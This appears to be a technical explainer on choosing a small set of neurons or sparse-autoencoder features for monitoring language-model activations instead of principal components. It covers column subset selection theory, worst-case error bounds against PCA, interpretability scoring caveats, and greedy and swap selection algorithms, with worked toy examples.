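# Selecting interpretable features to monitor neural networks instead of principal components

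## Neurons, dictionary features and principal components as things to watch

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called its activation vector, and passes that on. Someone who wants to monitor a network while it runs, for instance to notice that a language model has started on a topic it should refuse, can read those numbers directly instead of waiting for the output. But one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, produces about 2,300 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), and larger models produce more. A person at a dashboard, or a program that uses little enough compute to run on every token, can follow perhaps twenty of them.

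The standard way to reduce a network's activations to a few numbers to watch is principal component analysis (PCA), which combines all the activations into a few weighted sums. *A Statistical View of Column Subset Selection* (Sood and Hastie, 2024) calls such sums "dense and difficult to interpret" and treats a small subset of the original variables as the sparsest alternative. In a network, the original variables are the neurons, which are the individual coordinates of the activation vector. Since about 2023, researchers have also been able to choose from dictionary features, which a small auxiliary network learns from the activations.

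### Variance, covariance and principal components

Run the network on many inputs, write down one layer's activation vector for each, and stack the vectors. The result is the activation matrix, with one row per input (or token) and one column per neuron. A real one can have millions of rows. A toy version with four tokens and four neurons is enough to show the arithmetic:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
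|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Token 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Token 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A neuron's variance is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. Neuron A is always 3 away from its mean, so its variance is 9. The four variances add up to 16, the total variance of the matrix. Covariance measures whether two neurons move together. It is the product of their signed distances from their means, averaged over all tokens. The covariance of A and B is 6, because B tends to be high when A is high. It is 1 for B and C, and 0 for every other pair.

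PCA first subtracts each column's mean. It then chooses one weight per neuron, with the squared weights adding to one, so that the weighted sum has the largest possible variance. That sum is the first principal component (PC). The second PC is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those whose weights are at right angles to the first set, and so on. The weights are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix (the table of all the variances and covariances), and standard software returns them in order. In the toy matrix, the first PC is about 0.81 A + 0.59 B + 0.05 C, with zero weight on D. Its variance is 13.35, which is 83% of the total.

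A PC of a Gemma layer has about 2,300 weights, few of them exactly zero. A great many different patterns of neuron activity could make its value jump, so a person who sees a jump learns only that some of those neurons changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, gives two more reasons why PCs may fit badly. PCA forces its directions to be at right angles, while the concepts inside a network can overlap. It also ranks directions by their variance over the whole data set, but much of what people want to know matters only in particular contexts.

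### Neurons that respond to several things

Reading single neurons avoids the blending. Some neurons have an obvious subject, but many don't. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found near the end of ResNet50, an image classifier. One fired for lipstick and wild boars, so an alarm based on it would go off for both. The other fired for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses the term polysemantic for neurons like these, which fire in response to many unrelated features.

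The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts, comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). It proposes that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. This works because few concepts are present on any one input. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Suppose a network encodes "French" by raising two neurons together, and "legal text" by raising the first and lowering the second. The two directions are at right angles and there are no more concepts than neurons, yet the first neuron rises for both concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that rotating the directions away from the neuron axes is enough to make neurons polysemantic.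 Under either explanation, selecting neurons more carefully does not make the selected neurons any less polysemantic.

The severity of the problem depends on the part of the network. Inside a transformer's MLP blocks (the parts that transform each token's vector on its own), a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which gives individual coordinates some distinct role in the computation. The residual stream, the running sum to which every block adds its output, has no such operation, and a concept there may lie along any direction. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) does not use the word "neuron" for residual stream coordinates. Selection algorithms can run on either kind of coordinate, but there is less reason to expect those selected from the residual stream to match concepts that people can name.

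### How a sparse autoencoder makes new candidates

If concepts lie along directions that are not neuron axes, one can try to learn the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with two steps. The encoder maps an activation vector x to a much longer vector z of feature activations, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vz + c

Here W and V are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and f is a function that sets most entries of z to zero, in the simplest case by zeroing every negative value. Each entry of z is the activation of one dictionary feature, and the matching column of V is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small on average over a large stock of activations:

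loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on total feature activation, weighted by the constant λ. The penalty makes the SAE reconstruct each vector from a few features. Without it, the encoder could memorise its input, because z has more dimensions than x, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes. Designers usually also fix the columns of V at unit length. Otherwise training could shrink every zⱼ and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making z any sparser.

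The sparsity penalty also shrinks the values of features that are present, so newer designs impose sparsity more directly. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest entries of z and zeroes the rest, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature.

PCA is closely related to the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that produce dictionary features. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, states in a footnote that PCA gives the smallest reconstruction loss if the encoder and decoder are both linear. Before the threshold, a dictionary feature is a weighted sum of all the neurons, so it is no less a mixture than a PC is. The hope of naming it rests on its being zero on nearly every token and positive on a few, because one can then look for what those few have in common.

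In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. Each SAE had 73,728 features, 32 for every coordinate of the layer, and 80 to 320 of them were active per token, depending on the setting. The active features change from token to token, so this sparsity does not by itself produce a short list to watch. The monitors considered here read the same k features on every input, and those k still have to be chosen from the 73,728.

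Training may also fail to find the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most frequent ones, while a top-k SAE recovered 43%. This is a concern for monitoring because the events worth an alarm are often rare. Real SAEs can also learn a substantially different dictionary when retrained from a different random start.

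### Three aims that call for different choices

Whatever the candidates are, which twenty are best depends on the purpose. One aim is to reconstruct the activations, which means choosing the columns that best predict all the others. Another is to predict a labelled property, such as whether the text is in French. A third is to preserve the model's output, so that the network would behave nearly the same if it used only the chosen quantities. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) measures output preservation for SAEs by replacing the original activations with the reconstruction and comparing the rise in the model's prediction error with the rise when zeros are used instead.

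The toy matrix can show the aims pulling apart. Suppose tokens 1 and 3 are French, and suppose the rest of the network computes its output as ten times neuron D and ignores the other neurons. Now keep a single quantity and fill in the four neurons from it with the best linear guess:

| Kept | Variance recovered (of 16) | Tokens sorted correctly as French or not, with one threshold (of 4) | Output on the four tokens (true values 20, 0, 0, 20) |
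|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 13 | 2 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Neuron B | 12.4 | 3 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Neuron C | 2 | 4 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Neuron D | 1 | 2 | 20, 0, 0, 20 |
| First PC | 13.35 | 3 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |

Among the neurons, A gives the best reconstruction, because it accounts for its own variance of 9 and also predicts 4 of B's 5 units of variance. It is useless for detecting French, which requires C, and for predicting the output, which requires D. The first principal component explains slightly more variance than A but is equally useless for predicting the output.

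These numbers are contrived. In a real layer the columns correlate in complicated ways, so a neuron chosen for one aim will usually carry some information relevant to the others, though how much has to be measured. But the aims can favor different neurons in real layers too. A neuron's variance depends on how widely its activation varies, while its effect on the output depends on the weights later layers apply to it. A label someone has given the inputs need not correlate with either.

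### What counts as interpretable

Calling C "the French neuron" in the toy example assumes that somebody has worked out what C means. To interpret a real feature, researchers usually collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and have a language model write a short label for them. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, did this for all 36,864 features of one SAE trained on SmolLM2, another small language model. One feature that would be easy to put on a dashboard has a label describing instructions to the user of a program, "especially the verb 'click'".

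In practice, a feature counts as interpretable if its label predicts when it fires. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) gives a language model the label and fourteen passages, ten random and four chosen because the feature fires on them. The score is the model's accuracy in identifying which passages activate the feature. Other tests don't use labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) shows a language model five passages and asks it to identify the one that does not activate the feature.

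Dey, Taylor and colleagues ran a similar test with people in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*. They ordered images along a neuron or a PC of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and showed 22 participants the ordered row beside a shuffled copy. Anyone who can't tell which row progresses coherently can't be finding meaning in the direction. On average, participants did better with PCs than with neurons in every layer, which counts against the assumption that combining neurons always makes a direction harder to understand. Still, seeing that a row of images changes smoothly is easier than naming the change in a way that holds up on new inputs.

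The label scores should be treated with some caution. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests in which a scorer reads a label and judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit it. Most of the passages were cropped around the token where the feature fired hardest. A rule that ignored the label and answered yes whenever the centre token was marked reached 0.979 balanced accuracy, against 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, and the rule's score drops to 0.880 if the marks on the negative examples were placed at random. Labels do carry some information. On freshly cut passages, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it was given the true label and 0.013 when it was given a shuffled one.

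A feature can also score well while reflecting little of what the network has learned. When Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of an SAE at random values, or held them close to their random starting point, the label score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and often got scores similar to those from trained transformers, though the features tended to fire on just one or a few distinct tokens, which makes them easy to label accurately.

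Column selection algorithms use none of these tests. They work from the numbers in each column, and a column can be excellent for reconstruction even if nobody can say what it represents. For example, another feature in Marcílio-Jr and Eler's list has a label that combines file extensions, abbreviations such as the M in "M.V.P.", and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". A selection algorithm would choose it over the "click" feature if its column helped the objective more. Anyone who wants features with clear meanings therefore has to discard badly labelled candidates before the selection or check the selected features afterwards. Checking by hand is practical only afterwards, because a person can read through twenty features in an afternoon but not 36,864.

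## How much variance a chosen subset can retain

Reconstruction is the easiest of the three aims to study in theory because it requires only the activation matrix, with no labels or further runs of the network. Computer scientists call this task column subset selection. The goal is to choose k columns of a matrix whose weighted sums approximate all the columns as closely as possible.

### The objective

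Subtract each column's mean from the activation matrix and call the result X. Suppose someone has chosen a set S of k neurons. For every neuron in the layer, least-squares regression finds the weighted sum of the chosen columns that best predicts it. The predictions form a matrix of the same shape as X. Geometrically, this matrix is the projection of X on the span of the chosen columns (the set of all their weighted sums), so write it P_S X. Least-squares errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, so the squared sizes add up:

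‖X‖² = ‖P_S X‖² + ‖X − P_S X‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Since ‖X‖² is fixed, maximising the projection also minimises the error. Altschuler, Bhaskara and colleagues (2016), in *Greedy Column Subset Selection*, maximise the projection, while Sood and Hastie minimise the error. The variance retained is ‖P_S X‖² divided by ‖X‖².

A shortcut for finding the variance a single column retains is to sum its squared covariances with every neuron, itself included, and divide by the column's variance. Neuron A in the toy matrix has covariances 9, 6, 0 and 0, so it retains (81 + 36)/9 = 13 of the 16 units of variance, as before.

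Multiplying a candidate column by a nonzero constant does not change how much variance it retains, because the regression adjusts its weight to compensate. Rescaling the neurons to be reconstructed, however, can change which candidate is best. Dividing every neuron in the toy matrix by its standard deviation makes the total variance 4, of which A retains 1.8 and B retains 2.0, so B replaces A as the best single choice. Whoever chooses the subset has to decide beforehand whether a neuron that varies a lot deserves more weight than one that varies a little.

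Finding the exact best subset is infeasible at realistic sizes. There are more than 10⁴⁸ ways to choose 20 neurons from 2,300, and the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a fast algorithm that always finds the best one. The limits below apply to the best possible subset, whether or not an algorithm finds it.

### Principal variables

Statisticians came to the same problem from another direction. In 1984 McCabe proposed selecting "principal variables", and the most popular of his four criteria picks the subset that leaves the least variance in the other variables once the chosen ones are known. The two literatures developed separately until Sood and Hastie proved that both minimise the same quantity:

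error per token = Tr(Σ − Σ_{•S} Σ_S⁺ Σ_{S•})

Σ is the covariance matrix of the neurons, Σ_S is its block for the chosen neurons, and Σ_{•S} holds the covariances of all the neurons with the chosen ones. The ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which works even when some columns are redundant, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The subtracted term is the covariance that the chosen neurons predict, and the diagonal of the remainder holds each neuron's unexplained variance.

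So nobody has to store the activation matrix, which would contain more than a trillion numbers for one layer of Gemma-2-2B and 500 million tokens. The covariance matrix has about 5 million, and a program can compute it batch by batch, discarding the activations along the way.

Sood and Hastie also describe a model in which there is a true subset to find. In it, k variables can vary in any way, and every other variable is a weighted sum of those k plus independent noise. Column subset selection then gives the maximum likelihood estimate of which variables are the k. With enough data it finds the right ones, provided (among other conditions) that each of them influences enough of the others. A trained layer is unlikely to work like this, with 20 neurons generating the other 2,280. For a network, the best subset is better thought of as a good summary, and a quite different subset may be almost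 as good.

### Choosing from a separate pool

Choosing dictionary features requires a version of column subset selection in which the candidates are different from the columns to be reconstructed. *A Fast Greedy Algorithm for Generalized Column Subset Selection* (Farahat and Ghodsi, 2013) defines this version with a source matrix, which supplies the candidates, and a target matrix, which is to be reconstructed. Here the source is Z, the table of feature activations, with one row per token and one column per dictionary feature, and the target is X. The task is to choose k columns of Z so that the projection of X onto their span is as large as possible.

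Ordinary column subset selection is the case where Z equals X. *Interlacing Polynomial Method for Matrix Approximation via Generalized Column and Row Selection* (2023) lists several other special cases, including sparse approximation, where the target is a single vector. That vector could be a column of labels such as "French" or "not French", so the same mathematics applies to one way of predicting a known property.

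The covariance formula also applies here. It needs the covariances among the features and those between features and neurons. For an SAE with 73,728 features, the table of covariances among features has about 5.4 billion entries, but it is still far smaller than the table of activations.

### Why k principal components are an upper limit

A linear reconstruction estimates each neuron's activation from k readings per token. The estimate for neuron j is a weighted sum of the readings plus an offset, with the same weights and offset for every token. Subtracting the means removes the offsets, so the table of estimates is an n × k matrix of readings times a k × p matrix of weights, where n is the number of tokens and p the number of neurons. This product has rank at most k, meaning that all its columns are weighted sums of the same k columns.

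The Eckart–Young theorem shows that no matrix of rank k or less is closer to X than the reconstruction from the first k PCs, so any other k readings leave at least as much error. *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA* (Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis, 2015) applies this argument to readings that are weighted sums of the original variables, but the argument doesn't depend on where the readings come from. It holds for SAE features even though they are nonlinear functions of the activation vector, because each feature's activations still fill just one column of the table.

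The limit applies only when the decoder is linear and the readings are the same k quantities for every token. An SAE can use different features for each token. Even if it activates only one feature per token, chosen from a dictionary of 1,000, the table of reconstructions can have rank 1,000. An SAE with 80 active features per token can therefore retain more variance than 80 PCs, but this isn't evidence of how well 80 fixed features would do. The limit is also exact only on the data used to compute the PCs. On new text, a chosen subset could in principle retain more variance than PCs fitted to the old text.

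### Three neurons

A layer of three neurons is small enough that every subset can be compared by hand. Each neuron has variance 1, so the total variance is 3. Neurons 1 and 2 have correlation 0.6, as do neurons 2 and 3, and neurons 1 and 3 are uncorrelated.

| Kept | Own variance | Variance retained (of 3) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 (or 3) | 33.3% | 1.36 | 45.3% |
| Neuron 2 | 33.3% | 1.72 | 57.3% |
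| First PC | – | 1.85 | 61.6% |
| Neurons 1 and 2 (or 2 and 3) | 66.7% | 2.56 | 85.4% |
| Neurons 1 and 3 | 66.7% | 2.72 | 90.7% |
| First two PCs | – | 2.85 | 95.0% |

Neuron 2 retains the most variance of any single neuron because it accounts for all of its own variance, which is 1, and predicts 0.36 of the variance of each neighbour. The first principal component, which is 0.5 times neuron 1 plus 0.71 times neuron 2 plus 0.5 times neuron 3, retains only 4.3 percentage points more of the total variance.

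The best pair is neurons 1 and 3. They are uncorrelated, and each predicts 0.36 of neuron 2's variance, so together they recover 1 + 1 + 0.72 = 2.72. A procedure that picked the best single neuron first, which is neuron 2, and never dropped it would miss this pair. Neurons 1 and 2 recover 1 + 1 + 0.56 = 2.56. Neuron 2 alone predicts only 0.36 of neuron 3's variance, and neuron 1 is uncorrelated with neuron 3. Together they predict 0.56 because the regression can use neuron 1 to subtract part of neuron 2 that is unrelated to neuron 3.

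Own variance, the summed variance of the chosen neurons alone, is 66.7% for all of these pairs, but the variance retained ranges from 85.4% to 90.7%. In a real layer, ranking neurons by own variance can select a very poor subset, since the twenty neurons that vary most may all vary together.

The guarantees for choosing columns by variance are weak. *A determinantal point process for column subset selection* (Belhadji, Bardenet and Chainais, 2020) gives an error bound for drawing columns at random with probability proportional to their squared length. The bound is the error of k PCs plus a term proportional to the total variance. With k = 20 and 90% confidence, the second term alone exceeds the total variance until one has drawn about 2,800 columns, more than a Gemma-2-2B layer has.

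A small difference in variance retained can correspond to a large relative difference in error. The best pair of neurons retains 4.3 percentage points less variance than two PCs, but its error is 85% higher (0.28 versus 0.15). Most of the theory concerns this ratio of errors.

### How much worse the best neurons can be

In ordinary column subset selection, every matrix has some set of k columns that leaves at most k + 1 times the squared error of k PCs. The result comes from *Matrix Approximation and Projective Clustering via Volume Sampling* (Deshpande, Rademacher and colleagues, 2006). As Belhadji and colleagues restate it, one draws k columns at random, with probability proportional to the squared volume of the box that the columns span. Long columns that point in different directions span a large box, so the draw favours varied neurons over near-copies. The average squared error over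 such draws is at most k + 1 times that of the PCs, so at least one set must meet that bound.

The factor k + 1 is the best possible for matrices in general. For example, suppose k = 1 and two neurons have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, like two noisy copies of the same signal. The first PC averages them, which cancels some of the noise and leaves an error of 0.1. Keeping one neuron and predicting the other from it carries over the first neuron's noise and leaves an error of 0.19. As the correlation approaches 1, both errors approach 0 and their ratio approaches 2, which is k + 1. For larger k, there are matrices where every choice of k columns gives a ratio arbitrarily close to k + 1.

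For a monitor with twenty readings, the factor is 21. If 20 PCs retain 98% of the variance, the theorem guarantees that some set of 20 neurons retains at least 58%. If the PCs retain less than about 95.2%, their error multiplied by 21 exceeds the total variance, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

A chosen subset can retain much less variance than the same number of PCs even when the ratio of their errors is modest. Suppose 100 neurons each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation 0.25. The first PC retains 25.8% of the variance, while any single neuron retains 7.2%. The ratio of errors is only 1.25 because both leave most of the variance unexplained. Roughly the same thing would happen if a network spread a signal thinly over many neurons, because a PC can combine the weak signals from all of them, while a single neuron carries only a small part.

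Belhadji and colleagues prove better bounds for some matrices using each neuron's leverage score, which is the sum of its squared weights in the first k PCs. If most neurons have a leverage score of zero, the leading PCs are close to a selection of neurons. Suppose that only 100 of 2,300 neurons have non-zero scores and that the variance beyond the first 20 PCs is spread evenly over the remaining directions. Then the error of their random selection method is on average at most 1.7 times the error of 20 PCs, instead of 21 times. They also prove a version for scores that are small but not zero. But if the leading PCs draw on nearly every neuron, as one would expect in a language model, these bounds give no improvement.

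In real data sets, a chosen subset often retains far more variance than in the worst case. Sood and Hastie scaled 774 investment portfolios of the asset manager BlackRock to variance 1 each, then selected among them using only an estimate of the covariances. Six portfolios retained more than 90% of the variance. For small subsets, the selection needed only one more portfolio than PCA needed components to retain the same share of the variance.

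Boutsidis, Mahoney and Drineas (2008) found in *Unsupervised Feature Selection for Principal Components Analysis* that ten of 481 stocks summarized daily prices nearly as well as ten principal components. They measured the largest error left in any single direction, so the result doesn't show how much total variance the stocks retained. They also found it hard to explain why these ten stocks were representative. Four came from the industrial sector, which they suggest is because the sector is so diverse. Caterpillar Inc. is a familiar company, but its price is in the summary because of what it predicts about hundreds of other companies, which its name doesn't reveal. Similarly, a good label for a neuron doesn't reveal what the neuron predicts about other neurons.

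Financial prices tend to move together, so a few numbers can summarise them well, but other data are harder to compress. Boutsidis and colleagues report that for collections of web documents, with one column per word, the top 5% of PCs captured on average only 12.5% of the matrix's size. The same number of columns could not have captured more. Yet in a collection that mixed pages about Evansville, Indiana, with pages about Florida, the five selected words included "evansville", "florida" and "their". This is a favourable case, because the researchers had picked ten collections in which simple clustering already separated the topics, but it shows that a useful selection may retain very little variance.

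### Choosing more than k columns

The comparison so far allows the neurons and the PCs the same number of readings. Allowing more neurons than PCs improves the guarantee quickly. According to *Optimal Column-Based Low-Rank Matrix Reconstruction* (2011), some set of r columns leaves at most (r + 1)/(r − k + 1) times the squared error of k PCs, and this trade-off is close to the best possible. Setting r = k gives back k + 1. With k = 20 the numbers are:

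| Neurons read | Most error they need leave, relative to 20 PCs |
|---|---|
| 20 | 21 times |
| 39 | 2 times |
| 59 | 1.5 times |
| 219 | 1.1 times |

Adding nineteen neurons reduces the factor from 21 to 2. After that, progress is slow, and getting within a fraction ε of the PCs' error takes about k/ε neurons. Deshpande and Vempala, in *Adaptive Sampling and Fast Low-Rank Matrix Approximation*, construct matrices for which no set of k/(2ε) rows is enough to match the error of k PCs to within a fraction ε. They state the result for rows instead of columns.

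Whether 39 readings are acceptable depends on whether a program or a person monitors them. A program can follow 219 neurons as easily as 20, but each additional neuron gives a person more to interpret and follow. The comparison also favors the neurons because it uses 39 of them and only 20 PCs, and 39 PCs would retain more variance than 39 neurons.

### Why the worst-case bound fails for dictionaries

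The factor of k + 1 holds when the candidates are the columns to be reconstructed. Each chosen neuron then at least reconstructs itself, and the pool as a whole contains everything in X. Neither may be true of an arbitrary dictionary. Suppose the layer's activations vary along a single direction, and every feature in the pool is uncorrelated with that direction. One PC reconstructs the activations perfectly, while the best feature leaves all of the variance unexplained, so no finite factor can bound the feature's error relative to the PC's. The guarantees that Altschuler and colleagues prove for a general pool therefore compare the selected columns with the best subset in that pool, not with PCs, so they can hold even when the pool is poor and the reconstruction is useless.

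A dictionary can also do better than the neurons. In the three-neuron example, a dictionary feature equal to the unweighted sum of the neurons would retain 61.5% of the variance, more than neuron 2's 57.3% and almost as much as the first PC's 61.6%. Adding the neurons to the pool of dictionary features restores the k + 1 bound, because the best subset of the combined pool retains at least as much variance as the best set of neurons of the same size. The dashboard may then include a few neurons.

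When none of the k chosen sparse features fires on a token, all the readings are zero, so the regression makes the same prediction for every such token. If twenty features each fire on 0.5% of tokens, at least 90% of tokens get this same prediction. If those tokens vary as much as tokens in general, the twenty features retain at most about 10% of the variance. In the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, the average feature fired on only 0.1% to 0.4% of tokens, so more than 90% of tokens would activate none of twenty average features.

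Some features fire far more often than average, and a selection that maximises retained variance will tend to include them. This may be unsuitable for a monitor, because a feature that marks a rare but alarming event contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction.

### Regressing on an activation or projecting on a direction

Each SAE feature has an activation and a decoder direction, so "the variance retained by these k features" can mean several things.

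Variance retained is defined here by regressing on the feature activations, the numbers that the monitor displays, with the best-fitting weights. Projecting on the decoder directions ignores those activations and keeps the part of each token's activation vector that lies in the space spanned by the k directions. This projection uses the vector's dot products with the directions, which don't pass through the encoder's threshold and are rarely zero.

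Either projection or regression can retain more variance. Suppose a feature's decoder direction is neuron A in the toy matrix, which has a total variance of 16. Projecting on that direction keeps only A, which retains 9. If the feature fires equally strongly on tokens 1 and 2 and is zero elsewhere, its activation matches A exactly, and regression retains 13 because it also predicts B. If the encoder also reads neuron C and has a higher threshold, so that the feature fires only on token 1, regression retains 6.7 while projection still retains 9.

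The same distinction explains the gap between own variance and variance retained. Projecting the three-neuron layer onto the axes of neurons 1 and 3 keeps those two neurons and sets neuron 2 to its mean, so it retains exactly their own variance, 66.7%. Regression on the same two neurons also predicts neuron 2 and retains 90.7%. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis favor unconstrained regression, arguing that constraining the decoder leads to a worse choice of readings. They add that variance "explained" is hard to define for correlated readings, whereas reconstruction error is always well defined.

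One can also keep the SAE's own decoder and drop the terms of all features outside the chosen set. This method uses the same readings as the regression but fixes the weights in advance, so it never retains more variance than the regression. It can do worse than guessing the mean, for instance when a dropped feature normally cancels part of a kept feature's contribution.

For monitoring, the regression is the fairest measure because it measures how much a reader could work out from the displayed numbers. Displaying the dot products instead would take very little computation, but a feature's label describes only the tokens on which the feature fires, and the dot product also varies on the other tokens.

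### Sparse PCA

Sparse PCA limits each component to at most r neurons. When r is the number of neurons in the layer, this is ordinary PCA, and when r is 1, it amounts to selecting individual neurons.

In the three-neuron example, the best component that uses two neurons is neuron 2 plus about a third of neuron 1. With regression, it retains 58.9% of the variance, compared with 57.3% for neuron 2 alone and 61.6% for the first PC. Traditional sparse PCA would instead weight neurons 1 and 2 equally, because it looks for the component whose own variance is largest. That component retains 57.1%, slightly less than neuron 2 alone. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis warn that the two objectives can have very different solutions under a sparsity constraint, and they recommend minimising the reconstruction error directly.

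The method uses column subset selection to choose r neurons, then combines them into k sums. About k/ε neurons, up to a constant factor, are enough to bring the reconstruction error within ε of the error from k principal components, and some matrices require at least k/ε. The sums add no information, since the neurons they combine can reconstruct the data at least as well when read separately.

Sparse PCA offers a shorter display. Twenty components might come within 10% of the error of twenty PCs and still fit on one screen, but in the worst case they would draw on at least 200 neurons between them. The basic version of the method builds all its components from the same neurons, so each component could be a mixture of all 200. An iterative version builds the components one at a time and can keep each of them sparser, but its guarantee is somewhat weaker. With either version, someone still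 has to find out what each component means, and that may be no easier than for a PC if the neurons in it are polysemantic.

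## How greedy selection works, step by step

Searching every possible set of 20 neurons is infeasible, so column-selection programs look for a good set that may not be the best. Greedy selection adds one neuron at a time, choosing the one that most increases the variance retained, given the neurons already chosen. It never removes a neuron once added. Sood and Hastie rate greedy selection and a swapping method, described below, as the published algorithms that are fastest and perform best in practice.

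### The update rule

The obvious way to find the next neuron is to add each candidate in turn and rerun the regression. The update rule gets the same answer with far less arithmetic. It keeps a residual covariance matrix R, which holds the variances and covariances of whatever the chosen neurons fail to predict. Before the first choice, R is just the covariance matrix Σ. Each step then has three parts:

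1. Score every candidate j: score(j) = Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ² / Rⱼⱼ
2. Add the candidate with the highest score, and call it p.
3. Subtract what p explains: Rᵢⱼ ← Rᵢⱼ − Rᵢₚ Rₚⱼ / Rₚₚ, for every i and j.

The score for a neuron p applies the shortcut for the variance a single column retains to the leftovers, the part of the data that the chosen neurons don't predict. It exactly equals the drop in unexplained variance from adding p, because regressing on the chosen neurons and p together gives the same predictions as regressing on the chosen neurons first, then regressing the leftovers on the part of p that the chosen neurons don't predict. Farahat, Elgohary and colleagues prove this for a data matrix in *Greedy Column Subset Selection for Large-scale Data Sets* (2013), and Sood and Hastie restate the algorithm so that it needs only covariances.

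In the three-neuron layer, where neuron 2 has correlation 0.6 with each of the others, the numbers come out like this:

| | Score at step 1 | Residual variance after choosing neuron 2 | Score at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.72 | 0 | – |
| Neuron 3 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Neurons 1 and 3 start out uncorrelated, but their residual covariance after step 1 is 0 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36. Each therefore scores (0.64² + 0.36²)/0.64 = 0.84 at step 2. Greedy selection takes either one and retains 1.72 + 0.84 = 2.56 units of variance, or 85.4% of the total. The best pair, neurons 1 and 3, retains 90.7%.

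### Swaps and backward elimination

If greedy selection ended with neurons 2 and 1, one swap corrects the mistake. We remove neuron 2, keep neuron 1, and score the candidates again. Neuron 3 scores 1.36 and neuron 2 scores 1.20, so we add neuron 3.

Sood and Hastie's swapping algorithm does this for each chosen variable in turn and stops after a full pass without a swap. No single replacement can improve the final set, but replacing two variables at once still might, so Sood and Hastie run the algorithm from several random starting sets and keep the best result. On the BlackRock portfolios, swapping with 25 starts consistently beat greedy selection, and for small subsets it matched greedy selection's performance with one fewer portfolio.

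Backward elimination starts with every neuron and repeatedly drops the one whose removal leaves the least unexplained. Here, dropping neuron 2 leaves 0.28 units unexplained and dropping neuron 1 or 3 leaves 0.44, so it drops neuron 2 and keeps the best pair, neurons 1 and 3. But reducing that pair to a single neuron would retain only 45.3%, whereas greedy selection's first pick retains 57.3%. With a large dictionary, many different sets of a few thousand features would probably reconstruct a layer about equally well, so noise would also decide most of the early deletions.

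One advantage of greedy selection over swapping is that each set it picks contains all the smaller ones, so a single run gives a set of every size up to the largest. Adding a twenty-first reading to a dashboard therefore leaves the other twenty in place.

### Choosing dictionary features

When the candidates are dictionary features and the target is the neurons, the program keeps two tables. G holds the residual covariances among the features, and H holds those between neurons (rows) and features (columns). Farahat and Ghodsi derive the rule:

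score(j) = Σᵢ Hᵢⱼ² / Gⱼⱼ

Hᵢⱼ ← Hᵢⱼ − Hᵢₚ Gₚⱼ / Gₚₚ

Gᵢⱼ ← Gᵢⱼ − Gᵢₚ Gₚⱼ / Gₚₚ

Dividing by Gⱼⱼ, the feature's residual variance, makes the score depend only on the part of the feature that the already selected features don't explain. Farahat and Ghodsi point out that with a single target column, such as a label, this is the algorithm engineers call orthogonal least squares.

A person can also intervene between rounds. If the top-scoring feature has a useless label and the runner-up has a clear one and scores nearly as well, the person can choose the runner-up, and the update then accounts for that choice. The difference between the two scores is the amount given up in that round for the better label, though the choice also affects later rounds.

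### Time and memory

Greedy selection of k neurons from p takes time proportional to p²k. For 774 portfolios and k = 30, Sood and Hastie's program finished in under a tenth of a second, while recomputing the objective from scratch for each candidate took more than six minutes. Choosing 20 from 4,096 neurons is about 19 times as much work, so it should take under two seconds on similar hardware. One start of the swapping algorithm typically took less than half a second in their tests. That scales to roughly ten seconds for 4,096 neurons, so there is little reason to skip the swaps.

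A dictionary of 65,000 features is a bigger job, mostly because of G:

| | 4,096 neurons | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Covariances among candidates | 17 million (67 MB) | 4.2 billion (17 GB) |
| Covariances between candidates and neurons | same table | 266 million (1.1 GB) |
| Multiplications to choose 20, updating whole tables | 0.7 billion | 95 billion |
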